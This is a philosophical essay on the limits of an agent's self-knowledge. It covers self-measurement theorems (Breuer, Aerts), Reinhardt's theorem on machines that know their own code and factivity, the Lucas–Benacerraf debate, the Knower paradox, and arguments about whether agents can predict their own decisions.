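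An agent whose total state consists of 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, a number with 302 digits. Suppose the agent records its reports about itself in a register made up of 20 of those bits. The register has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible settings. If each setting identifies one particular state of the whole agent, the register can identify at most 2²⁰ states.

Choosing the marks cleverly can change which states have one, but not how many marks there are. For example, one setting could mean that the other 980 bits are all 0. Whenever the agent correctly displayed that setting, it would have a complete record of its present state in only 20 bits, much as a truthful report that every drawer in a cabinet is empty fully describes the drawers' contents. In nearly all of its states, however, the agent has no complete record.

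The agent can also use its register to answer any 20 yes-or-no questions about the other 980 bits. One register bit might record whether memory bit 437 is 1, another whether more than half of the memory bits are 1, and a third whether there are ten 0s in a row anywhere. All of these answers can be exactly right, though some require working space. Counting to 980, for example, takes ten bits, which the agent would have to set aside. If each question is about a different memory bit, a correct report determines 40 bits of the total state, the 20 it describes and the 20 it consists of, and leaves the other 960 unknown.

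The agent can also change which questions it answers. If its memory stays fixed, it can copy the first 20 memory bits into the register, then the next 20, and so on, until it has reported all 980 after 49 rounds. It can report any memory bit, but not all of them at once.

However large a register is, none of its bits can correctly record whether that same bit is 0, if 1 means yes and 0 means no. Suppose bit 7 has to record whether bit 7 is 0. If the bit is 0, the right answer is yes, so it should be 1. If it is 1, the right answer is no, so it should be 0.

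This failure is very narrow. Register bit 8 can record whether bit 7 is 0, and bit 7 can record whether it was 0 a moment ago. If the agent used 0 for yes and 1 for no, bit 7 would correctly record whether it is 0, whatever its value, but it could no longer record whether it is 1. The failure can also involve several bits. For example, bits 7 and 8 cannot both be correct if bit 7 has to record whether bit 8 is 1 and bit 8 has to record whether bit 7 is 0.

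Svozil gives a general argument of the same form, which assumes that measuring something always changes the result. He grants that in classical physics an observer could make the disturbance arbitrarily small, for example by attaching a very light measuring device to a very heavy object, whereas in quantum physics there is a smallest possible disturbance. For the 1,000-bit agent, the assumption is true of bit 7 when it is used to report on itself, but false of memory bit 437, which the agent can copy into the register without changing the original. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that most of the agent's state is inaccessible to it.

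### Breuer's theorem

The limit on the register is an instance of a theorem in physics. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proves that no observer can distinguish all present states of a system that contains the observer. The observer can be a person or a measuring device. The theorem applies to classical and quantum systems, whether they develop deterministically or partly by chance.

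*Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010) presents the theorem in terms of two maps. The restriction map takes a state of the whole system and gives the state of the observer within it. The inference map takes the observer's state and gives a state of the whole system, and it can be ambiguous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on relational quantum mechanics, Breuer's own version of the inference map assigns to each set of observer states the system states compatible with it after the measurement.

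Let R(s) be the state of the observer when the whole system is in state s. The proof needs two assumptions:

- The observer is only part of the system. There are at least two different system states, s and t, for which R(s) = R(t).
- What the observer infers must agree with the observer's own state. If its state after the measurement is r, it can infer only system states in which the observer is in state r.

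Suppose the observer could identify both s and t exactly. Its state is R(s) whenever the system is in s, so R(s) would have to indicate that the system is in s and no other state. Likewise, R(t) would have to indicate that the system is in t and no other state. But R(s) and R(t) are the same state, which cannot indicate both. So the observer can identify at most one of s and t exactly.

The second assumption restricts the theorem to present states. If the observer tries to determine what state the system was in yesterday, the observer's own state may have been different then, and the proof no longer applies.

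The theorem applies to the 1,000-bit agent if we treat the register as the observer and the whole agent as the system. The first assumption holds because two states of the agent can differ in memory bit 437 and have the same register setting. It would fail for an agent in which 500 of the bits always duplicated the other 500, since either half would be a complete record of the whole. Such a record is possible because the duplication reduces the number of possible states from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁵⁰⁰.

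An agent can know things that are not currently in its register. A man knows his telephone number even while he is thinking about lunch, because he can bring it to mind when he needs it. Breuer's theorem allows this, since it restricts what an observer can distinguish at one moment, not which facts it can look up one after another. Such knowledge is no reason to count all 1,000 bits as the observer. That would make the first assumption false again, because any difference in the agent would then be a difference in the observer, but being in a state is not enough for having a record of it. A stone is also in a different state whenever anything about it is different, and nobody thinks it knows this.

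The theorem does not rule out an outside observer knowing the system's complete state. A technician with a larger computer could copy all 1,000 bits at once. Breuer concludes that an observer in quantum physics cannot measure certain correlations between itself and an outside system, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a second apparatus outside both can measure them.

### Observing one's own accuracy

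Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, also argued that no observer can perfectly observe its own state. Breuer's proof uses pairs of states that the observer cannot tell apart, whereas Aerts looks for a particular fact that the observer cannot observe, as in the example of register bit 7.

In Aerts's model, an observer answers yes or no, and the answer is part of the observer's own state. It observes a property perfectly only if it answers correctly for every state of the observed system. Otherwise a detector stuck on "yes" might count as perfect about half the time without observing anything. The observer must also be able to swap its answers, so that it can test for the opposite property.

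Aerts argues that a robot that perfectly observes whether its own battery is low cannot also perfectly observe that it does so. If the robot swapped its answers, it would have to answer "no" when asked whether its observation is perfect. But that answer would be correct, which would make the observation perfect, so the robot should have answered "yes". Aerts compares this with the liar paradox, in which someone says that this very statement is false.

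The proof has a weak step, which assumes that the robot with swapped answers is an imperfect observer. The definitions guarantee only that it can test for imperfection. Aerts has also just argued that an observer that is perfect about one of its own properties is perfect about it in every state, which would leave no imperfect state to produce the paradox. His theorem is therefore less secure than Breuer's, whose proof does not involve swapping answers.

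Even if the theorem is correct, the robot loses very little, since it would still report a low battery whenever the battery was low. Aerts says that real observers can observe many properties perfectly with a high probability of success, but cannot observe whether a given observation was perfect. A second observer could check the first, but it couldn't observe whether its own observations were perfect.

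### What fits and what does not

Suppose a chess computer has a gigabyte of memory and a one-megabyte program. It has room for a complete copy of its program, and it can print that copy in the middle of a game. It can also display, without error, how many positions it has examined since the last move and whether its king is in check. But except in a few unusually simple states, it cannot keep in one part of its memory a complete record of what the whole memory contains at that moment.

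The limit on present states should apply to people as well. If a person's brain is a finite system and she reports on herself with only part of it, that part cannot register every difference in the present state of the rest. She can still know that she is hungry without knowing which of the enormous number of total states compatible with hunger her brain is in.

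## Can a machine know its own program and also know that its beliefs are true?

A computer can hold a complete copy of its own program without knowing that the program is its own, and it might hold only true beliefs without knowing that they are all true. Logicians have shown that an idealised machine that reasons perfectly about arithmetic can know which program is its own or know that all its beliefs are true, but not both.

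### The knowing machine

Alexander (2018), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, imagines asking a machine to list everything it knows. The machine prints "1 + 1 = 2", "there are infinitely many primes", and so on without end. It also prints sentences about its own knowledge, such as K(1 + 1 = 2), where K means "I know that". The theory applies whether or not the machine is conscious. The machine knows a sentence φ, and Kφ is true, if φ appears on its list. The machine's code is the program that generates the list.

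Logicians give every sentence and every program a number. The statement that program 5,000 lists a certain sentence then becomes a statement about numbers, which the machine can reason about like any other.

Alexander's machine meets these conditions:

- Logic: it knows every logical truth, and if it knows both φ and "if φ then ψ", it also knows ψ.
- Arithmetic: it knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of adding and multiplying whole numbers.
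- Self-reflection: it knows that it meets the conditions above.
- Factivity: everything it knows is true, or in symbols Kφ → φ.

*A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2018) adds that whenever the machine knows something, it knows that it knows it (Kφ → KKφ).

A machine can be factive without knowing that it is, just as a telephone directory can contain only correct numbers without including a statement that they are all correct. For example, a machine that lists exactly the consequences of Peano arithmetic is factive, but it does not know this because K does not appear in the axioms.

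### Benacerraf and Lucas

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's first incompleteness theorem to argue that human minds cannot be machines. The theorem applies to formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. For any such system that contains enough arithmetic, Gödel constructed a sentence that is true if and only if the system does not prove it. A consistent system, which never proves both a sentence and its negation, cannot prove this sentence, so the sentence is true. Lucas claimed that for any machine anyone proposed, he could see that its Gödel sentence was true, while the machine could not prove it. He concluded that he was not that machine.

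Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a paper first published in 1967, rebuilt this argument with its premises in the open. Suppose that I can prove only truths. Suppose also that some program W meets three conditions:

- I can prove that W's output includes basic arithmetic.
- I can prove that everything W lists follows from things I can prove.
- W lists everything that follows from things I can prove.

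The second condition lets me prove that W is consistent, since whatever follows from truths is true. The first condition lets me express this in arithmetic as a statement about W's program. By the third condition, W lists that statement too. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency, so the three conditions cannot all hold.

Lucas would reject the third condition and conclude that no program can match him. Benacerraf pointed out that one of the first two might be false instead. I may be a Turing machine (a computer with unlimited memory) whose program is too complicated for me to discover. He concluded that if I am a Turing machine, my nature prevents me from obeying the ancient instruction to "know thyself". Even if I had a readable copy of my program, I could not prove both that it includes arithmetic and that I can prove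 everything it can.

In *Satan stultified*, first published in 1968, Lucas (2003) replied that telling a man he is a machine is empty if nobody may say which one. This seems too harsh. We can know that a safe has a combination without knowing what it is. The claim that some program generates everything a person can prove also has content, because there are many sets of sentences that no program can list.

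Lucas also accused Benacerraf of a subtler fault called omega-inconsistency. Benacerraf's machine has some program number, but Lucas thought that each particular number could be shown to be the wrong one. However, if an agent can prove only truths and its program is number 5,000, it cannot prove that its program is not number 5,000. Gödel's theorems show at most that, for each number, the agent cannot prove that number to be its own. Lucas treated this as proof that the number is not its own.

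Lucas answered that anyone who claims he is equivalent to a system T must admit that T is consistent, or T would be a poor model of him. Given that T is consistent, he can see that T's Gödel sentence is true. But he sees this only on the supposition that he is T. If he is T, both he and T can prove "if T is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true", but neither can prove the Gödel sentence without assuming that T is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had made this objection, and Lucas replied that he could not himself believe "T is consistent, but I cannot see that its Gödel sentence is true". Perhaps he could not, but it might still be true of him. Similarly, nobody can sensibly believe "it is raining and I don't know that it is raining", although this is often true of people who are indoors and haven't noticed the rain.

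### Why a machine cannot know both

William Reinhardt turned Benacerraf's conclusion into a theorem in the 1980s. Alexander's short proof of it starts with a machine that meets the conditions above and also knows its code e and that it is factive. Knowing its code means that for every sentence φ, the machine knows that Kφ is true if and only if program e lists φ. Knowing that it is factive means that for every φ, it knows Kφ → φ.

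The proof uses a diagonal sentence, which is a sentence built to refer to its own provability, truth or probability. Here, the diagonal sentence is a sentence G that is provably equivalent in arithmetic to "program e never lists G". Gödel's method for building such sentences resembles the way a program prints its own code. G contains instructions for constructing a sentence, and following them produces G.

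The machine can now reason as follows:

1. By arithmetic, G is true if and only if program e never lists G.
2. I am program e, so I know G if and only if program e lists G.
3. Therefore G is true if and only if I do not know G.
4. Whatever I know is true, so if I know G, then G is true.
5. Suppose I know G. Then G is true by step 4, so I do not know G by step 3. This is a contradiction, so I do not know G.
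6. By step 3 again, G is true.

The machine has now proved G from things it knows. Since it knows whatever follows from what it knows, it knows G. But it has also proved that it does not know G, and everything it proves is supposed to be true. So no machine can meet all these conditions.

Only step 4 uses the machine's knowledge that it is factive. If the machine is factive but does not know it, it gets no further than step 3. We can finish the argument from outside and conclude that G is true and that the machine will never list it. The machine can prove "if I am right about G whenever I know it, then G is true", but it cannot prove the "if" part.

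### A truthful machine that knows it is truthful

A machine can know that it is factive if it does not know its code. To build one, Alexander writes down the conditions for a knowing machine, including factivity, and adds the axioms of arithmetic. His machine knows exactly what follows from them. The list of what it knows therefore includes Kφ → φ for every φ, and he checks that everything on the list is true.

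Reinhardt thought such a machine could also know that it has some code, without knowing which. Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000 using difficult results about ordinal numbers, which extend counting beyond the finite. Alexander says the proof was so hard because Carlson's machine had to know that it was truthful. The machine is a truthful version of the agent that Lucas thought incoherent, since it knows that it is a machine but cannot tell which one.

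Carlson's machine knows that some program generates its knowledge, but it does not know which one. Similarly, a woman can know that someone in the office takes her milk without knowing who.

Like other machines, this one can write out its own program and study it, but still not know that the program is its own. Similarly, a man who reads his own medical file with the name removed can learn everything in it about the patient without knowing that he is the patient.

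### A truthful machine that knows its code

Alexander's other machine knows its exact code and is factive, but does not know that it is factive. He constructs it in four steps.

1. For each number n, he writes a set of axioms, Σ(n). It contains the rules for K, apart from factivity, and the axioms of arithmetic. It also contains the claim "I know a sentence if and only if program n lists it". For each axiom φ, it contains Kφ as well.
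2. Some program lists all the consequences of Σ(n), and there is a mechanical way of finding it from n. Call its number f(n).
3. For most n, programs n and f(n) list different sentences. A machine that believed Σ(n) would then have a false belief about its code. Kleene's recursion theorem, the result behind self-printing programs, guarantees at least one n for which the two programs list the same sentences.
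4. For this n, he defines the machine as the one that knows exactly the consequences of Σ(n). Its belief that it is program n is now true, and so are its other axioms. Since whatever follows from truths is true, the machine is factive.

The last step is an argument that we can make but the machine cannot, because the argument needs a notion of truth that covers every sentence the machine can state. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a language like the machine's cannot define truth for its own sentences.

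Adding factivity to Σ(n) would make the machine inconsistent, even though factivity is true of the original machine. Kleene's theorem would still supply a suitable n, but the machine could then go through all six steps of Reinhardt's argument and derive a contradiction. Because every sentence follows from a contradiction, it would list "0 = 1", and factivity would therefore be false of the new machine.

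*Do the Self-Knowing Machines Dream of Knowing Their Factivity?* (Aldini, Fano and Graziani, 2015) defines a machine that knows both its own code and its factivity "in a specific case". This is consistent with Reinhardt's theorem, which is about machines that know both in general.

### What the machine can say in its own favour

Löb's theorem limits how far Alexander's machine can endorse its own knowledge. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is the unproved claim that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Most mathematicians would say "if I ever prove Goldbach's conjecture, it is true". According to Löb's theorem, a machine that knows its code can know the same thing about itself only if it already knows that the conjecture is true.

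Let φ be the conjecture and suppose that the machine knows Kφ → φ. Because it knows its code, it can construct a diagonal sentence L that it knows to be equivalent to "if I know L, then φ". It then reasons:

1. If I know L, then I know "if I know L, then φ", because the two are equivalent.
2. If I know L, then I also know that I know L. Together with step 1, this means that if I know L, I know φ.
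3. If I know φ, then φ is true. So if I know L, then φ is true.
4. Step 3 is equivalent to L, so L is true.

The machine has now proved L, so it knows L, and it knows that it does. It then derives φ from step 3. So it has proved Goldbach's conjecture merely from its confidence that it would be right about the conjecture. The same reasoning works for any φ, including false ones, so a truthful machine cannot have this confidence about sentences it does not know.

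Conversely, if the machine knows that 7 is prime, it also knows "if I know that 7 is prime, then 7 is prime", because this follows by logic. So it can endorse each sentence on its list individually, but it cannot endorse the list as a whole or any sentence missing from it.

Gödel's second theorem follows if we take φ to be "0 = 1". The machine knows that 0 is not 1, so to the machine, "I do not know that 0 = 1" is equivalent to "if I know that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it could know this only if it knew that 0 = 1. A truthful machine that knows its code therefore cannot know that it is consistent, let alone that it is always right.

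The machine that knows it is factive knows that everything it knows is true and that 0 is not 1, so it knows that it will never list "0 = 1". Suppose that it is in fact program e, and that this program works out the consequences of some axioms. By Gödel's second theorem, the machine does not know that program e will never list "0 = 1". It can be sure of its own consistency only because it does not know that it is program e. Benacerraf had already noticed this possibility.

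This second machine's gap is also limited. Suppose that whenever the machine knows a sentence, it also knows that it knows it. Then, for every sentence it knows, it can run program e until e lists the sentence, and so prove that it and e agree about that sentence. It cannot prove that they also agree about the sentences that neither ever lists, as it would have to do to know its code.

If a machine doesn't know its own program, or doesn't know that its beliefs are true, a different machine can know the missing fact about it. Alexander describes infinite series of machines in which each one knows the codes of all the machines, including its own, and knows that the machines below it are factive. No machine in the series knows that it is itself factive, and the lowest one doesn't know this about any machine. Such a series cannot descend forever, at least if the machines also know some basic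 facts about computable ordinals.

### The Knower paradox

These results assume that we can reason about knowledge without contradicting ourselves, and an older puzzle casts doubt on this. Suppose someone writes on a blackboard, "I do not know the sentence on this blackboard." If she knows the sentence, it is true, so she does not know it. This is a contradiction, so she does not know the sentence, and it is therefore true. But she has now proved it, so it seems that she does know it. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a paradox of this kind, now called the Knower, in 1960.

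The paradox needs only the assumptions that knowledge is factive, that she knows this, and that she can come to know something by deducing it from what she knows. She need not be a machine or know her code. In the blog post *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* (with comments from 2025 and 2026), Schwarz uses the paradox against Lucas's argument. Lucas relies on essentially the same assumptions when he says that he can come to know a Gödel sentence by following the proof. Schwarz thinks that our concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief are subtly inconsistent. We can still use them in most contexts, he says, but we cannot rest serious philosophical arguments on them. Benacerraf had derived a similar contradiction in an appendix to his paper and admitted that it cast doubt on his own conclusions.

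The paradox does not refute Reinhardt's theorem, because K works differently there. In the machine's language, K attaches to a whole sentence, as in "I know that 7 is prime". The woman at the blackboard uses "know" with a name for a sentence, which lets her sentence refer to itself. To construct a sentence about its own ignorance of that same sentence, the machine must write "program e lists" in place of "I know", and it can do this only if it knows its code. A machine that does not know its code can therefore know that it is factive without contradiction. But ordinary English does let us talk about knowing the sentence on the blackboard, so it remains open how closely K matches what people mean by knowledge.

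Schwarz and Alexander also disagree about which assumption to give up. Schwarz thinks the easiest to give up is that the knower comes to know the sentence by proving it. Alexander (2012), in *The Rule of Global Necessitation*, prefers to deny that she knows that her knowledge is factive. He argues that we may conclude that an agent knows what we have proved only if the agent knows everything our proof used. The obvious objection is that truth is part of what "knowledge" means, so anyone who understands the word knows that knowledge is factive. Alexander answers with a distinction from a 1951 lecture by Gödel. A mathematician may have good empirical reasons to think that her mathematics is sound, and so know it in one sense, without being able to prove it mathematically.

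Replacing knowledge with belief, which need not be true, would not help. Alexander cites a theorem that Richmond Thomason published in 1980. Suppose an agent can refer to sentences by name, knows its logic, believes that it believes whatever it believes, and believes of each of its beliefs that it is true if held. By the theorem, such an agent believes everything. Schwarz similarly argues that if a program generates a person's mathematical beliefs, and those beliefs are consistent with arithmetic, their consequences cannot include a formula stating that those consequences are consistent.

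Schwarz first took this to show that a person cannot consistently believe their own mathematical beliefs to be consistent. A commenter found a gap in the argument. A man whose only mathematical belief is that 0 = 0 could also think, in plain words, that his mathematical beliefs are consistent, without ever having considered Schwarz's formula. Schwarz agreed, though he still suspects that there is a real paradox.

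Whether anyone can prove that the mind is not a machine can depend on how such paradoxes are treated. Stern (2018), in *Proving that the Mind is Not a Machine?*, gives a proof that assumes classical logic and the theory of truth KF. Peter Koellner had shown that under another theory of truth, DT, the claim can be neither proved nor refuted. Stern's proof has an odd defect, because KF proves that the mind is not a machine but cannot prove that this conclusion is true.

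### From ideal machines to real agents

Reinhardt's theorem applies to a machine that draws every logical consequence of what it knows. No bounded agent does this, and the theorem fails without this assumption. For example, a short program could print three lines: its own complete text, labelled as such; "2 + 2 = 4"; and "every sum that this program prints is correct". All three lines would be true. A contradiction would arise only if the program also drew all the consequences of these lines, but it stops after the third.

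People also fall short of the ideal because some of their beliefs are false. No theorem is needed to show that a woman who believes whales are fish cannot know that all her beliefs are true.

In the theorem, "know" also has a much stronger meaning than in ordinary life, something like "prove, given unlimited time". Shapiro (2006) makes this point in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, a short message to a logicians' mailing list. If a suitably idealised version of a person is Turing machine e, that person cannot prove with mathematical certainty that they are e, but may have very good inductive evidence for it. Shapiro credits essentially this point to Gödel's 1951 lecture.

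A machine could collect such evidence by reading the file it was started from, asking the engineer who installed it, and comparing its answers to a million questions with those of program e. By everyday standards it would then know its program, much as we know our blood groups from a laboratory report.

If the machine also has good evidence that its proofs are sound, it has good evidence for G. This causes no contradiction as long as its list contains only what it has proved, because G is about that list and the machine has not proved G. Similarly, Benacerraf said that Gödel's theorems do not rule out an imaginary machine called Maud convincing herself that her Gödel sentence is true, provided that she does not mistake this conviction for a proof.

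Lucas objected that Maud is a machine, so her program produces her convictions as well as her proofs. He was right that some program generates both. We could put everything Maud believes on one longer list. If this list were factive and she drew every consequence of it, Reinhardt's theorem would apply to it as well. But a list that includes conclusions from evidence will probably contain some mistakes. Maud may also regard such conclusions as probable without fully accepting them, in which case they do not belong on the list.

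## Can an agent predict what it will do?

People regularly predict their own actions, as when they say they will be home by seven, and they are often right. Yet several philosophers and scientists have argued that no agent can completely predict itself, even if everything it does follows from earlier causes. It may do the opposite of whatever it predicts. It may need longer to work out what it will do than to do it, and working it out may change what it then does. These difficulties rule out some predictions, but fewer than people sometimes suppose. An agent can also know what it will do because it has decided to do it.

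### Contrary agents

Suppose an engineer connects a lamp to a screen so that the lamp goes off when the screen shows "on" and comes on when the screen shows "off". No forecast on that screen can be correct. In *The Open Universe*, Ismael (2023) imagines offering $10,000 to anyone who stakes a dollar and correctly predicts such a switch, provided they show the switch their prediction. They would lose even if they knew exactly how the switch worked, although that knowledge would let them write a correct prediction on a piece of paper that the switch cannot detect.

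In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven proved a similar result about people. Suppose a forecaster tries to infer from some data whether a diner will choose soup or salad. The diner knows what data he has, has time to work out what follows from them, and wants to prove him wrong. If the data implied that she would choose soup, she would work this out and order salad. So the data imply either a false prediction or none at all. Keeping the prediction secret does not help the forecaster, because the diner can derive it herself.

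However, she must want to prove the forecaster wrong badly enough. If the soup is worth 10 to her and the salad 7, she will give up the soup only if surprising him is worth more than 3. She must also be right about what he knows. And with only two dishes on the menu, she cannot prove everyone wrong. A waiter who knows that the forecaster will say "soup" and that she will defy him can predict that she will have the salad.

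An agent that predicts its own choice normally knows its own data and its own prediction, so it cannot keep them secret from itself. (A chess computer could hide its forecasts by storing them in a file that the move-choosing part of the program never reads.) A person could therefore defy her own prediction, but few people care enough about proving themselves wrong to eat something they do not want. Even a diner who did care that much would know that she was going to eat one of the two dishes, and that it would be the one she had not predicted. Vague predictions are safer here too. With a hundred dishes on offer, Scriven's forecaster can be fairly confident that she will not choose the last one on the menu.

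### The cost of simulating oneself

In the 1930s the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to predict correctly, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose a program H could do this. A programmer could then write a program that runs H on its own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. It would run forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stop if H predicts that it will not, so H would be wrong about it.

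Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies Turing's proof to decision-making agents. He treats an agent as a program that takes a question and answers yes or no, or never answers. By Turing's argument, no method can predict, for every agent and question, whether the agent will answer and what it will answer.

Real agents do not have for ever, as Lloyd acknowledges. If a dog has not decided to run away by a certain point, it has to fight. So he also considers agents with a time limit, and counts silence at the limit as "no". These agents are predictable, since anyone can run a copy until the time is up. But no general method can always make the prediction within the limit:

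1. Number all the agents. Suppose that one program could predict, within the time limit, how any agent would answer any question.
2. Then we could build a contrary agent. Given question number k, it works out how agent k would answer question k, and gives the opposite answer.
3. This agent also keeps to the time limit, so it is on the list. Say that it is agent 812.
4. When it gets question 812, it must give the opposite of agent 812's answer. But it is agent 812, so this is impossible.

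Lloyd writes that "it is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself." This is right if the simulation goes through every step, because an agent that needs a thousand steps to decide will need at least a thousand to simulate itself deciding. The problem would be worse if the agent began its decision by simulating that decision, since the simulated agent would also have to begin with a simulation.

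But Lloyd also concludes that an agent cannot know its decision beforehand without effectively simulating the whole process, which his proof does not show. The proof is about methods that work for every agent, including the contrary one. An agent predicting itself needs only a method that works for itself, and that method may not require simulating the whole process. For example, suppose a program counts to a billion before answering any question and then always answers yes. Anyone who reads the program can predict its answer immediately, and the program itself could display "I am going to say yes" before it starts counting.

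Lloyd grants that some decisions are predictable, including his own choice of lunch. For years he and his wife went to the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu for a long time, felt that anything was possible, and then ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew he would. Lloyd tells the story to show that a choice can be a mystery to the person making it but not to others. But his wife presumably predicted his order from his previous ones, without simulating his thoughts, and he could have used the same evidence to predict it himself.

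An agent can often make coarse or statistical predictions about itself without running a simulation. Before a chess computer with a clock has chosen which piece to move, it can predict that it will move within thirty seconds. A man who has been late for work on 180 of the last 200 days can estimate that he has about a 90 per cent chance of being late tomorrow, without knowing what will delay him.

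### Predictions that change what they predict

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a predictor can never have fully up-to-date information about itself, because taking in the information changes its state. Donald MacKay made a related argument about choice in 1960. Suppose a scientist examines a man's brain and calculates that he will go to a party, assuming that he does not hear the prediction. If the man hears and believes it, his brain state changes, and the prediction may no longer be correct.

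The scientist might be able to find a prediction that allows for this and comes true if the man believes it. MacKay replied that the man would still not be mistaken to reject it, since it describes what will happen only if he accepts it. Until he has made up his mind, then, he is not bound to believe any prediction of his choice. MacKay may be right about that, but the man can still accept such a prediction and be correct. MacKay's argument also does not apply to the many things the man will do whatever he believes, such as breathing during the next five minutes.

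Ismael uses the term "interference" for the effect of a representation on what it represents. Interference can be negative, as with the contrary switch, or positive, as when an insecure man's worry that his lover will leave drives her away. She argues that because we use our knowledge to guide our actions, we can use any prediction of our actions as a reason to do something else. For example, a woman who has finally decided on the cautious option may angrily do the opposite when her partner says he knew she would choose it. Ismael concludes that we cannot make our own future stable enough to be known.

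This conclusion is too strong. The woman could overturn a prediction that she will go to work tomorrow, but the prediction will come true if she has no wish to overturn it. Knowing something does not generally require that nobody could have made it false. Ismael also says that interference varies in strength. It is greatest for our own voluntary movements, and we have no influence on the next eclipse.

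An agent can also account for how its prediction affects what it does. In 1954, Herbert Simon showed that a public election forecast can be correct even though people react to it, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed the same for economic forecasts. The same reasoning applies to a single person. Suppose Ruth plans on Sunday to run at six on Thursday morning. The more confident she is that she will run, the fewer precautions she takes, such as putting the alarm clock on the other side of the room. If she puts the chance of running at p, the real chance is 0.9 − 0.5p.

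If she predicts 0.9, she takes few precautions and the chance falls to 0.45. If she then lowers her prediction to 0.45, she takes more and the chance rises to 0.675. When she predicts p, the chance is 0.9 − 0.5p, so her prediction is correct if p is 0.6. She can find this number without algebra by repeatedly changing her prediction to match the new chance, because each revision halves the error.

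A value that comes out unchanged in this way is called a fixed point. One always exists if a small change in the prediction makes only a small change in the real chance. The chance cannot be below a prediction of 0 or above a prediction of 1, so the two must be equal somewhere from 0 to 1. The contrary lamp has no fixed point because its chance of coming on jumps from 1 to 0. If it comes on for every prediction below 0.5 and stays off otherwise, the chance never equals the prediction.

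Scriven thought that a contrary person could defeat statistical predictions too. If the forecaster says that she will choose from the first half of the menu r per cent of the time, she can do so 100 − r per cent of the time. This defeats every forecast except 50 per cent, which her rule makes correct. To defeat that one as well, she would need a rule under which her percentage jumps at some point as his forecast rises. But a correct forecast of 50 per cent would not help him predict what she will order tonight. Ruth's 0.6 is also correct, but she can't tell from it whether she will run this Thursday.

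### Knowing by deciding

If someone asks Ruth whether she will have tea or coffee, she normally considers which she would like, decides on tea, and then knows that she will have tea, without looking for evidence about her habits. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe compared a man's shopping list with the notes of a detective who follows him round the shop. If both say "butter" but the man has bought margarine, the detective's mistake is in his notes, while the man's is in what he bought. An intention is like the shopping list because its purpose is to make the world match it.

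*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) traces a similar thought to Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that we can make claims about our own present actions true or false, rather than trying to discover whether they are true. David Velleman later called this epistemic freedom. Before Ruth decides what to drink, she may justifiably come to believe that she will have tea or that she will have coffee, because whichever belief she settles on will make itself true. She doesn't have this freedom about whether she will win a raffle.

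Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, builds on Anscombe and Velleman. In his model, Ruth grows more confident that she will decide on tea as tea comes to seem the better choice, and she has made her decision when she is certain. Her confidence helps to bring the decision about, so she has enough evidence for her belief at every stage. Otherwise, the belief would be wishful thinking. Joyce assumes that Ruth regards the act as under her control, so that if she decides on tea, she will have tea.

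Knowledge by deciding avoids the extra computation that simulation requires, because the agent runs through its decision only once. It also uses positive interference, which makes the belief true. But the agent has this knowledge only after it has decided, so Ruth cannot use it to find out at breakfast what she will decide at lunch, unless she makes the decision at breakfast.

### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

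Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi have argued that someone choosing between options should not assign probabilities to them while she is deciding. Levi says that deliberation crowds out prediction. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) starts from the common idea that a person's degree of belief is the rate at which she would bet. Suppose Ruth prefers tea to coffee, and someone offers her a bet that pays £10 if she chooses tea. She should be willing to pay any price below £10, because she can choose tea and collect the money. Her betting rate is therefore 1. If this measures her belief, she is already certain that she will choose tea. But Levi holds that an option must be a serious possibility for the person choosing, so coffee would no longer be an option. Every option worse than the best would be removed in the same way, and advice about how to choose rationally would have nothing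 left to exclude.

Levi allows that Ruth may have such probabilities, but she cannot use them in the ordinary way to work out which option is best. He thinks that probabilities without this use are idle, though he does not say they are contradictory.

The bet is a poor measure of what Ruth expects, because it gives her a new reason to choose tea. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, concludes that in such cases betting rates differ from probabilities, not that the probabilities do not exist. Likewise, a drop of water has a temperature even if a hot thermometer warms it during measurement. Joyce also thinks that these probabilities exist but are hard to measure. He agrees with Levi that they should not affect how good an option looks, since "I shall probably do it, so I should" is bad reasoning. But he thinks we need them to explain how deliberation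 leads to action.

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, rejects Levi's view altogether. He argues that if it were right, a rational person's probabilities would have gaps every time she deliberated, which would cause trouble for standard principles about how to hold and revise probabilities. He also suggests many uses for probabilities of one's own options.

Liu and Price think that much of the dispute is about words. Ramsey holds that an intention is not a belief, though forming one gives a person evidence about what she will do, while Joyce counts the intention as partly a belief. But both allow that a person who is deliberating may set aside evidence about what she is likely to choose, though only for the choice she is making now. Ramsey noted that we can treat our later actions as a factual question, "Shall I be able to keep it up?", if we think of our future self as if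 it were someone else.

So even if Levi is right, the loss to self-knowledge is small. Lloyd could have predicted his order on the way to the restaurant, and he knew it once he had decided. The dispute concerns only the minutes he spent with the menu. Even then, he could still remember what he had ordered before. Levi would say only that Lloyd could not turn that memory into a probability to use in deciding what to order.

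### When an intention is good evidence

Ruth's decision to have tea now is excellent evidence that she will have tea. She has no time to forget, the kettle is in front of her, and she is unlikely to want something else in the next minute. Her decision on Sunday to run on Thursday is weaker evidence that she will run, because several things have to go right first. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that she remembers the plan. If she remembers, there is a 70 per cent chance that she chooses to get up when the alarm rings, and if she does, a 90 per cent chance that nothing stops her. The chance that she runs is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 60 per cent.

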